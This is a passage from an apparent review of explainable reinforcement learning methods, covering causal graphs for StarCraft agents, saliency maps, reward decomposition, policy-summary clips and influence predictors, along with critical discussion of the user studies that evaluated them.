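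Madumal and colleagues defend approximate equations on the grounds that learning exactly how an environment works is difficult, and they only need equations "good enough" to explain particular cases. They add that a designer can easily specify the direction of the arrows and test them against data. This is a fair reply to a complaint about precision, since someone asking about a depot needs to know that it allows more soldiers, not exactly how many. But even perfect equations would leave out the depot-building clock, because they describe the game.

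The same team's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), concedes that the equations model the environment rather than the policy, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The 94.7 per cent result is therefore only indirect evidence about the policy. The prediction rule assumes that the agent does whatever is most effective, but people most need an explanation when it does not.

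Other researchers have applied causal models to the policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) builds a causal graph from the calculation that produces the policy, so the policy's choices are variables in the graph. This method works better for a planning program, whose calculation can be written out, than for a neural network trained through millions of small updates.

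Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, experiment on the trained policy instead. They add small random changes to its actions, record the effect on total reward, and learn a simple summary of which behaviour raises or lowers it. For a policy trained to swing a pendulum upright, the summary showed that it did better when swinging clockwise from the right than anticlockwise from the left. The task is the same in both directions, so the bias came from the policy and would not appear in a graph of how pendulums work. However, the method explains why a policy succeeds or fails overall, so it doesn't answer questions about a single action.

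### What an action makes possible

To design the follow-up, Madumal's team asked 30 people to watch StarCraft agents and explain the agents' behaviour in their own words. The 240 explanations most often referred to the agent's actions and to features of the game. References to the future were the next most common, such as saying that the agent built barracks so it could train soldiers later.

Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes C, an *opportunity chain*. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In the follow-up, the later action B is the *distal* action. Building barracks (A) enables the agent to train soldiers (B), and the soldiers help it win (C).

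The new method keeps the hand-drawn graph and adds a small decision tree and a neural network. The tree is trained to imitate the agent from its stored states and actions. The network uses the recent sequence of states and actions to predict which later action the current one enables. When someone asks why the agent trained a soldier instead of building barracks, the older method's explanation is that the agent wanted more soldiers in order to destroy the enemy. The new method's explanation is that the agent had fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers and that training another would enable it to attack.

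The tree also changes what a contrast means. In another example, the agent builds a supply depot when it has three barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks until the tree's output changes to building barracks, which happens just below two. The contrast between three barracks and fewer than two then shows when the tree switches actions and, if the tree is a good copy of the policy, when the policy does too.

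The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations in all six test problems, though sometimes only slightly. It was 97.4 per cent accurate for StarCraft and 88.7 per cent for a car that must climb out of a valley, where the equations reached 69.7 per cent at best. For the spacecraft, the gain was less than one percentage point.

But the program leaves out of its explanation any condition the tree uses that isn't on the action's path in the designer's graph, on the grounds that such a condition is causally irrelevant. This makes sense for explaining a good move. If a faulty agent built depots in response to the enemy's location, though, the tree might detect the fault, and the program would then leave it out of the explanation.

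Ninety people tested the new explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft's software. In the first, the agent fought an enemy, and in the second it rescued a missing unit. In the third, participants worked with the agent on a series of buildings and had to say what they would do next to help. Each person saw all three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation.

| Correct answers | No explanation | Chain of effects | Distal explanation |
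|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for the chain of effects in the fighting scenario.)

In all three scenarios, people gave significantly more correct answers with distal explanations than with no explanation. But distal explanations were clearly better than the chain of effects only in the scenario where people and the agent built together. This time, the original chain of effects had a significant advantage over no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and even that result fell just short of significance in a second statistical test (p = .056).

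The large gain in the shared task may come from the form of the question. A distal explanation gives the action that should come next, which is close to what a helper needs to know. The team says the reason needs further study.

Satisfaction rose along with accuracy in this experiment. In the shared task, distal explanations received the top mark for satisfaction in 42 per cent of ratings, compared with 23 per cent for chain-of-effects explanations. In the rescue scenario, where the difference in accuracy was smaller, none of the ratings differed significantly.

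### Learning the arrows from data

The follow-up still needed a designer to draw the graph, which may be impractical for larger problems. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) removed this step in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*. Their program draws the graph from an agent's recorded experience, adding an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second when all the other variables are known. It then calculates which arrows matter for each action.

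In a StarCraft task where the agent had to produce as many soldiers as possible, the program recovered several rules of the game, including that barracks require a supply depot. It found no arrow from workers to money, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues say this is because the agent had not tried building more workers often enough to reveal the connection. A designer would have drawn that arrow, and so hidden this useful fact about the agent's experience.

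In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) also learn the arrows from recorded games, though experts still choose the variables. Zhang and colleagues no longer label the arrows with actions, because they argue that in a game with many units, people learn little from such labels that they couldn't see by watching. For example, an arrow labelled "attack" always runs from soldiers to enemy buildings, because attacking is what soldiers do. Their graphs connect the numbers of different units and buildings, which suits questions about strategy better than questions about one move.

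They tested the method on MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game for research. For each pair of variables, a statistical model made of many small decision trees estimates

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here f predicts how much one count will change next, x stands for the other counts, and 0 and 1 stand for the suspected cause at its average value and at one standard deviation above it. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates fall on the same side of zero. A global graph covers all the recorded games, and a local graph shows the effects in one state. One local graph linked more barracks to more long-range fighters, and more long-range fighters to fewer enemy heavy fighters. A few steps later, a long-range fighter from the new barracks destroyed an enemy heavy fighter.

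These arrows depend on how the agent plays, on its opponent and on the rules of the game, and the graph does not separate the three influences. For example, an agent that never trained long-range fighters would produce no evidence about them. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as models of the policy's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning. The effects are causal only if the chosen variables include everything relevant, which is doubtful when unit counts leave out the units' positions.

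In a separate test on four games, the local graphs predicted between 86.0 and 91.4 per cent of the agents' actions. They were more accurate than an ordinary decision tree in three games and less accurate in the simplest. The test covered only states in which the graph had an arrow leading to the agent's action, so it did not measure accuracy in states where the method finds no cause.

Eight experienced strategy game players then tried the system. Each predicted what would happen next, sometimes with a local graph and sometimes with earlier game states and feature importance scores. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four out of eight without it. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the local graphs an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.50 for being satisfying. The global graph scored lower, at 3.75, for giving sufficient information, partly because it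 did not show whether each effect was positive or negative.

Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to estimate the size of the benefit. The questions also favoured the graph. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy fighters, the sort of relationship the graph's arrows display. The players had no other explanation to rate, so their high ratings aren't evidence that they preferred this one.

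One expert player was puzzled by a graph whose arrows showed that more heavy fighters led to fewer long-range ones and vice versa, until the experimenter helped them see this as a trade-off in what the agent could produce. These two arrows were also among the less certain ones, and both disappeared when the team applied a stricter statistical threshold to the global graph.

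## Strategy and arcade games: attention maps, reward bars and selected clips

The explanations of StarCraft agents stated a reason for each action. Other methods display information about the agent and leave people to work out the reasons themselves. A *saliency map* marks the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice. *Reward decomposition* splits a Q-value into different types of reward, usually drawn as bars. A *policy summary* is a short set of clips from moments when the agent's choice matters most.

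### How a program makes a saliency map

Many game-playing agents receive the screen image as their state. A program can map which parts of the image matter by distorting one small area at a time and measuring how much the network's output changes. Saulières lists two other approaches. One uses calculus to estimate the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. The other takes the map from an attention mechanism, a part of some networks that gives different weights to different areas of the image.

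Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used blurring:

1. The program runs the current image through the network and records the score for each action.
2. It blurs a small patch, for example around the ball, which makes the ball's position less certain.
3. It runs the blurred image through the network and records the new scores.
4. It calculates the patch's saliency from the changes in the scores.
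5. It repeats this for patches across the whole screen and colours each one according to its saliency.

The saliency of a patch centred on the point (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

Here zₐ is the score for action a with the original image, z′ₐ is its score with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all the actions. For example, suppose the scores are 2.0 for left and 1.0 for right, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2 and 1.6. The ball's saliency is then ½ × (0.8² + 0.6²), or 0.5. If blurring an empty corner changes neither score, the corner's saliency is 0.

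These maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues understood an agent that played Pong, a simple version of table tennis. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. From watching it play, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent was completely predictable.

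The researchers also tested the maps in a case where they knew the right answer. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. They trained one agent with an extra row of pixels on the screen, which showed the move an expert agent would make. A control agent had random pixels in the same place, so it had to learn from the game itself. The two agents' play looked almost identical.

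Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents and then watched the same videos with saliency maps. The share who correctly said the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent. Everyone saw the maps second, so part of the gain could have come from watching the videos again, but students generally explained their change of mind by citing the highlighted hints.

### Where, but not why

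The hint pixels were an easy case because the agent's fault was using them at all. Usually an observer also needs to know how the agent uses a highlighted object, which the map doesn't show. The formula squares the changes and adds them up, so it loses their direction and which actions they affected. In the example above, the ball would also have a saliency of 0.5 if blurring it had made the agent more likely to go left.

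Good Breakout players often dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. When a map highlights the tunnel, a popular guess is that the agent is aiming at it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this guess in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by mirroring the brick pattern, which moved the tunnel to the other side. In another test, they also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not.

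Someone who concluded from the original map that the agent aims at tunnels would have made the wrong prediction about the mirrored game. The result does not rule out a narrower habit, such as aiming at a tunnel in one particular place.

Researchers often make this kind of guess and seldom check it. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One claim, that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it, would be hard to disprove by experiment.

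Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers were still using the maps with such agents mainly for exploration, and describes an attempt to turn them into a more systematic measurement.

A map can also be a poor guide to where the agent gets its information. Blurring produces images that never occur in the game, and the network may react to them in unusual ways. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods that make maps by altering the image, using agents for four games. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) reports that each method's maps reflected the agent's sensitivity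 to one kind of alteration, so a different alteration could give a different map.

Another check tested whether the maps depended on what the agent had learned. Most did, but those from the Noise Sensitivity method depended less on the network's output layer, which calculates the final value of each action. A map that barely responds to changes in that layer reveals little about why the agent chose one action over another. The problem came from how the method calculated saliency, and basing the calculation only on the chosen action largely fixed it.

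Experiments with users have also found little evidence that saliency maps help. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pacman agent's behaviour equally well from maps of important objects and from plain screenshots. In a later Ms. Pac-Man experiment, people who saw one type of saliency map scored below chance.

### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

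Reward decomposition explains an action by what the agent expects to gain and lose from it. Designers first divide the reward into types, such as deliveries and collisions. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

This works because a return is a sum of rewards. If each reward is itself a sum of parts, the expected return splits into the same parts. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

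Suppose the parcel robot loses points for bumping into people and for using its battery. It can go through a busy lobby or along an empty back corridor, and these invented numbers are its Q-values:

| | Back corridor | Lobby | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 7.0 | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −3.4 | +2.9 |
| Battery | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **5.9** | **+0.1** |

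The two routes have nearly equal totals, but the parts show two large differences that almost cancel out. The lobby is much better for delivery, but the robot takes the back corridor because it expects to lose far fewer points from collisions there. Someone who thinks the robot is too cautious can see that the collision penalty is the part of the reward to change.

Towers and colleagues split the Q-value by when each reward arrives, whereas this method splits it by type of reward. Each part is still an average, so −3.4 for collisions could come from frequent small bumps or a rare serious accident. Influence predictors, a later method, also separate the sources of reward but leave the agent unchanged.

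The bars are arguably more faithful than a saliency map, because they show the numbers that the agent adds up to make its choice. To produce them, developers must train the agent with separate Q-values from the start and use a reward that divides into types people understand. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found that, on a simulated motorway, an agent trained this way collected about as much reward as an ordinary one.

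### Maps and bars in a tank game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars separately and together. They published a longer account of the experiment as *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The team built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four areas. Each turn, it must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when its own side is damaged. The agent learned six types of reward, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged", so showing one bar per type for each of the four possible actions took 24 bars.

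The saliency maps worked on whole objects instead of patches of pixels. To test whether a fort's size mattered, for example, the program made a big fort small and measured how much a Q-value changed. Separate maps covered health, size, whether an object was friend or enemy, whether it was a city or a fort, and the location of any tank.

None of the 124 participants had taken a course in AI, and the team excluded computer science students. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

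Researchers scored these descriptions as a measure of each person's mental model. Four ideas earned 25 points each:

- The agent acts consistently.
- It tries to maximise its score.
- It attacks enemies, not friends.
- It prefers large and healthy targets.

Scoring included small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for mistakes. Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation (F = 8.37, p = .005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points.

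This doesn't show that people need both displays. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who had not, the difference was significant (p = .012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = .086). The group with both displays also saw a row of maps for each of the four actions, while the maps-only group saw a single row for the chosen action, so the extra maps could partly explain why the group with both did better than the maps-only group.

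Attention maps and reward bars seemed to help people notice different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen attention maps.

The bars also exposed an error in the agent's estimates. They often showed a large expected loss from damage to friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. The cause was the learning rule, called SARSA:

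Q꜀(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q꜀(s, a) + α(R꜀ + γQ꜀(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning would use the best action in the next state s′. During training the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, and some of those random actions hit friends. The random actions stopped after training, but the estimates still included these accidents, which made the agent too cautious. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. The bars accurately showed the estimates behind each choice, even though those estimates predicted poorly what would happen.

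Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both displays predicted the agent least accurately and those with no explanation predicted it most accurately. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who had seen no explanations predicted this because that enemy's health was lowest, while one with both displays tried to weigh the agent's health, the targets' health and whether each target was a friend or an enemy, and chose wrongly.

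The bars did help when the agent's priorities were surprising. The agent ignored enemy tanks that were attacking friendly cities unless a tank was the only enemy present, and none of its six reward types concerned damage to tanks. At one such decision, fewer than a quarter of participants predicted the agent's choice, and 68 per cent of those who got it right had seen bars.

People who had seen bars often tried to predict the next set of bars and based their choice of action on that prediction. Those who saw only bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. Perhaps the bars distracted them from information they needed in the game.

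People who saw the bars also reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only maps (p = .007). Anderson and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction, so we don't know whether participants liked the display that improved their descriptions. They suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one, since at least three-quarters of those with no explanation predicted some of the decisions correctly.

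### Choosing which moments to show

Researchers can show people every decision in a game that has fourteen, but a longer game has thousands. Someone who watches a self-driving car in a traffic jam for an hour learns little about how it handles emergencies. Amir and Amir (2018) therefore wrote HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects clips of key moments in an agent's behaviour.

The program gives each state s an importance score:

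I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the best and worst actions available. In an empty corridor, the parcel robot's actions might have Q-values between 6.5 and 6.9, an importance of only 0.4. At the top of a staircase, they might range from −10 to 6, an importance of 16, so a clip of the staircase is more likely to enter the summary. (These numbers are also invented.)

In the experiments, the program ran the agent 50 times and kept a summary of five clips, each 40 states long. Each clip showed an important state and what happened just before and after it. When the program found a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced the less important state's clip with one of the new state.

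This can produce five clips of nearly the same event. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the replacement rule to keep the clips diverse. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one, and replaces that clip only if the new state is more important. A new clip of a dangerous staircase can then replace only the staircase clip already in the summary, so a less dramatic clip of the robot meeting a person can stay.

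Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they chose the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips misled people because the best agent took more risks early on.

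In a second experiment, with 48 people, the diverse version helped most with the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They chose the better agent more often after watching the basic HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it has left out.

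More seriously, the importance formula relies on the agent's own Q-values. If an agent hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values may be almost equal when a ghost is near, and the program will treat the moment as unimportant. The summary could therefore omit the mistake that people most need to see. The formula is also sensitive to terrible actions that no agent would consider. Later studies of Ms. Pac-Man instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions.

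Clips can also summarise a team. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people compared two graphical summaries of how several agents divide their tasks. They answered questions about the agents' coordination better with a new summary designed for teams than with separate graphs for each agent.

### Clips combined with maps or bars

A clip shows what an agent does but not which information it uses, so adding a saliency map might help. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* with 133 people and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had the normal reward. Another received points only for power pills, which briefly let it eat ghosts, and the third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

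Some people saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and others saw clips chosen at random. Half of each group also saw green highlighting from a saliency map. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it and chose which of two agents should play for them.

The choice of clips mattered more than the attention maps. People who saw clips of important moments picked the right objects significantly more often and were more satisfied. Without maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding maps made no significant difference to any of these results. People described the agents' strategies somewhat better when they saw maps with the important clips, but this difference was not significant.

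Most participants did not mention the maps when explaining their answers. One could see where the highlighting was but said they didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. The maps also appeared in videos, which made them harder to follow.

Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward bars and tested them in two settings. In the first, 127 people studied four cars on a simulated motorway. Each car received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right. "The Good Citizen", for example, received 8 points for the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. In the second, 159 people studied three Ms. Pac-Man agents. Participants had to say which of two rewards each agent prioritised, or whether it gave them equal priority.

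The bars significantly improved answers in both settings. Choosing important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only people who had no bars benefited significantly overall. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. The car called "Fast and Furious" received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people identified its priority at these rates:

| | Random moments | Important moments |
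|---|---|---|
| Without bars | 18% | 26% |
| With bars | 44% | 55% |

The confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap considerably, so the gain from 44 to 55 per cent could be chance.

The experiment suited the bars unusually well because participants had to judge which rewards an agent valued, which is exactly what the bars show. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers even based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, the same numbers the bars show. A question about where the agent would go next might have given a different result. The groups with bars also saw still images, while the others saw videos, so having more time to study each moment could explain part of the difference.

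People's satisfaction did not follow the accuracy of their answers. In the motorway task, satisfaction did not differ between the groups, although people who saw reward bars answered better. In Ms. Pac-Man, satisfaction averaged 4.93 out of 7 for random clips alone and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three displays. People liked important clips about as much as bars, even though the bars led to significantly more correct answers.

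Huber drew a similar conclusion in the 2024 dissertation, which covers these two projects and a third on counterfactual images. Explanations built into the agent, such as reward bars, did better than those added after training, but user satisfaction was still lacking.

### Learning a robot's policy from mistakes

Watching clips is passive, and a teacher would also set exercises. Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025, online August 2026), applies a method from mathematics lessons, in which pupils find and correct errors in a worked solution. Pupils taught this way tend to remember more later, even if they do no better at first.

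The lessons used two robots in small grid worlds. A taxi had to deliver a package while avoiding mud, and another robot could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced things like mud so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Each robot's reward was a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a feature of a move, such as entering mud, and each w is its weight. People see only the taxi's route, but the route narrows down the possible weights. If the taxi loses 1 point per step and takes two extra steps to avoid one square of mud, the penalty for the mud must be at least 2 points. If it drives through the mud rather than take four extra steps, the penalty can't be more than 4. A few well-chosen routes can teach someone the trade-off without any numbers.

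Thirty-nine people watched the same demonstrations and then did exercises in new grids. One group predicted the robot's route. A second group predicted it and explained their reasoning. The third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. Narayan chose the wrong routes from common errors in an earlier study. Everyone who made a mistake then saw the right answer. All three groups took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

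The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about the benefits and costs of the erroneous examples. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct routes on the first test (p = .528) or the second (p = .873). The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse, but this difference was not significant (p = .590). Narayan claims in the thesis's abstract that the method improves retention, but these results do not support that claim. With only 8 to 12 people per group on the second test, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, and those who came back may not have been typical.

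The written explanations were more informative. Most people reasoned about the costs and rewards of different features, as the designers of such lessons assume they will, instead of copying earlier routes. These people generally did better on both tests, but their reasoning may not have been the cause, since people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to think about costs.

People who saw erroneous examples did not rate the exercises as more helpful to their understanding (p = .252). Narayan had noticed in a pilot study that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is common, people will give lower ratings to an exercise meant to show them they are wrong.

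## A grid-world robot: answering "why not the other way?"

Reward bars require developers to build the agent around them. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, first posted in 2022, that leaves the agent unchanged. The method trains a few extra models alongside the agent and uses them to answer a user who expected the agent to go another way.

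The main example is a robot that moves one square at a time through a small grid, with a wall between it and its goal. A user expects it to go up and around the wall, which looks shorter, but it goes down. If the robot explained this from its policy alone, it would say that going down has the higher expected reward. With the new method, it says, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." The user now knows that the robot avoids stairs, and could block them off if the upper route is better.

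### One extra model for each source of reward

The team calls the extra models *influence predictors*. Each covers one source of reward c, such as the goal or the stairs, and learns from the steps the agent takes in training. It receives a reward only when that reward comes from its own source, and 0 otherwise. It has no effect on what the agent does. For each state s and action a, it learns the value

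U꜀(s, a) = |r꜀| + γ max U꜀(s′, a′)

This resembles the Q-learning rule, except that r꜀ is the reward from one source and the vertical bars remove its sign. A penalty of −1 therefore counts as 1, and a high value means that the robot can easily reach a large reward or penalty of that type.

When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program compares two routes:

1. It simulates the route the agent will take from here.
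2. It simulates a second route that begins with the user's action and then lets the policy take over. The user can also specify several actions or the whole route.
3. In every state on each route, it takes the highest value that each predictor gives to any action, and it averages these values along the route.
4. It assigns each source of reward to the route with the higher average, leaving out any source whose averages are similar.
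5. It puts the result into a template, using a phrase that a designer has attached to the reward, such as "fall down stairs".

The method needs a simulator that predicts the results of actions accurately. The second step can go wrong because a robot forced to go up one square may then follow its policy straight back. The user then gets a comparison with a route they never had in mind.

Saulières lists this method among six works that compare an agent's route with an alternative. An early one, *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), avoids the sudden return. It adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user asked about, and the bonus fades as the simulated agent gets further from its starting point, so the agent follows the user's suggestion for a while and gradually goes back to its own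 policy. The program then reports outcomes that occur on only one of the two routes, such as landing in a trap.

### Working through the stairs example

Suppose the upper route has five squares between the robot and the goal, and the lower route has seven. The stairs open off the middle square of the upper route. Falling down them costs 1 point and ends the attempt, while reaching the goal earns 1 point. With γ at 0.9, the influence of the stairs at different distances is:

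- **One step away:** 1, because the next step could be the fall.
- **Two steps away:** 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- **Three steps away:** 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The squares on the upper route are three, two, one, two and three steps from the stairs, so the average influence is

(0.81 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.88

From the lower route, the robot could reach the stairs only by going back past its starting point. The seven squares are between five and eleven steps away, and their average is

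(0.66 + 0.59 + 0.53 + 0.48 + 0.43 + 0.39 + 0.35) / 7 = 0.49

The stairs therefore have more influence on the upper route, and the program produces the sentence about falling. The goal also has slightly more influence on the upper route (0.82 against 0.75), which counts in favour of the route the robot rejected.

A drawback of averaging is that twenty more safe squares on the upper route after the stairs would lower its average, even though the robot would still pass just as close to the stairs.

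### A reachable penalty and an expected one

The "max" in the formula means the stairs predictor's value is based on the robot taking the quickest route to the stairs, although the robot's policy does the opposite. The predictor therefore measures how easily the robot could fall rather than its expected loss from falling.

This can make the explanation wrong. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that when the robot tries to walk on from the square beside the stairs, it falls one time in ten. The upper route takes six moves and the lower route eight, which gives these Q-values:

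Q(up) = 0.9 × 0.9⁵ − 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.46

Q(down) = 0.9⁷ = 0.48

The robot goes down because of the stairs, and the explanation is right. If the floor is dry, the robot never falls by accident, and the upper route is better:

| | Slippery floor | Dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of going up | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Q-value of going down | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average influence of the stairs, upper route | 0.88 | 0.88 |
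| Average influence of the stairs, lower route | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The stairs have the same influence in both buildings, although they affect the best choice in only one. A badly trained robot might go down on the dry floor out of a habit it picked up early in training. If it had explored the upper route enough for the stairs predictor to learn, the program would still give safety as the reason for going down. This explanation would present the robot's mistake to the user as a sensible precaution.

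The formula would measure the expected loss if the predictor used the action the policy prefers in the next state, instead of the action with the highest influence. The stairs would then count 0.07 points against going up on the slippery floor and nothing on the dry one. Yau and colleagues do this in their tally of future states, which follows the action with the highest Q-value. They prove that multiplying the tally by the rewards gives exactly the agent's Q-values when the agent stores its values in a table that starts at zero. Reward decomposition also uses the agent's own expectations.

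Influence predictors are therefore evidence about a choice rather than a record of it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested this evidence by using the predictors to guess the agent's actions. They added up the values for sources of reward, subtracted those for sources of penalty and picked the action with the highest result. In their grid world, this matched the agent's action 72 per cent of the time, and a classifier trained on the same values reached 76 per cent. Agreement was 83 per cent where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, and above 90 per cent at higher thresholds.

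The team concludes that faithfulness is very high when decisions matter most. But the predictors in this test used a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent used 0.99. A 1-point penalty three steps away counts as 0.25 under the predictors' discounting and 0.98 under the agent's. A threshold of 0.1 therefore selects squares within about four steps of a goal or a danger, where almost any competent agent would do the same thing. The harder cases are early choices between two long routes, the ones users ask about.

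### Predicting the next route

The first human study had 81 participants, who watched an agent, shown as a red triangle, travel to a green square in three different rooms. Each room also contained coloured shapes, some of them dangerous, and the agent could go up or down. Participants predicted its route and then saw the right answer, with one of these explanations:

- **None:** only the right answer.
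- **Q-values:** the average Q-value along each route, such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down.
- **Heatmap:** a map of the room coloured by the agent's highest Q-value in each square.
- **Experiential:** a sentence from the influence predictors, for example that going down leads through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and going up feels safer.

To make everyone guess wrong in the first room, the researchers chose which shape was dangerous only after each participant had answered. The same shape stayed dangerous in the second and third rooms, and the researchers scored the predictions for those two.

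| Explanation | Second room correct | Third room correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |
| Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |

People who saw experiential explanations predicted significantly better than people who saw none. They also did better than the Q-value and heatmap groups, but not significantly. Each group had only about 20 people, so the gap between 86 and 67 per cent is a difference of four people.

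In ratings from 1 to 5, experiential explanations scored significantly higher than heatmaps for satisfaction (3.71 against 2.63) and completeness (3.62 against 2.42). For understandability they scored 4.38, significantly higher than both Q-values (3.28) and heatmaps (3.00). They had the highest average on every question except trust. The team reports no significant advantage in ratings over seeing only the right answer, although this was the only comparison in which experiential explanations clearly improved prediction.

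Participants' comments suggest why the sentence helped. In the experiential group, 71 per cent justified their predictions with the kind of information the explanation contained, compared with 28 per cent for Q-values and 21 per cent for heatmaps. The other groups relied more on what they had seen the agent do before. This fits Narayan's finding that people learning a robot's policy mostly reason about the costs of features in its surroundings.

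However, the experiential sentence also named the dangerous colour, which was all that participants needed for the next room. Telling participants that blue squares made the agent lose a point might have worked just as well, without any influence predictors or simulated routes, but the study didn't test this. One participant asked for the missing reason: "what makes the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares".

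### A harder game in disguise

The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent, called Jade, had to gather materials and make a series of tools to dig up a diamond. Fifteen influence predictors covered things like collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe, fighting zombies and staying healthy.

With so many sources, an average over the whole route would give little information about the next few steps, so the program looks only at the action in question and the five steps after it. It finds the most influential source in each state and lists these sources for both options. In one explanation, Jade got wood from a sparse forest and would next prioritise a table, a stone pickaxe and stones. In the dense forest, she would instead have had to think about her health and dangerous zombies.

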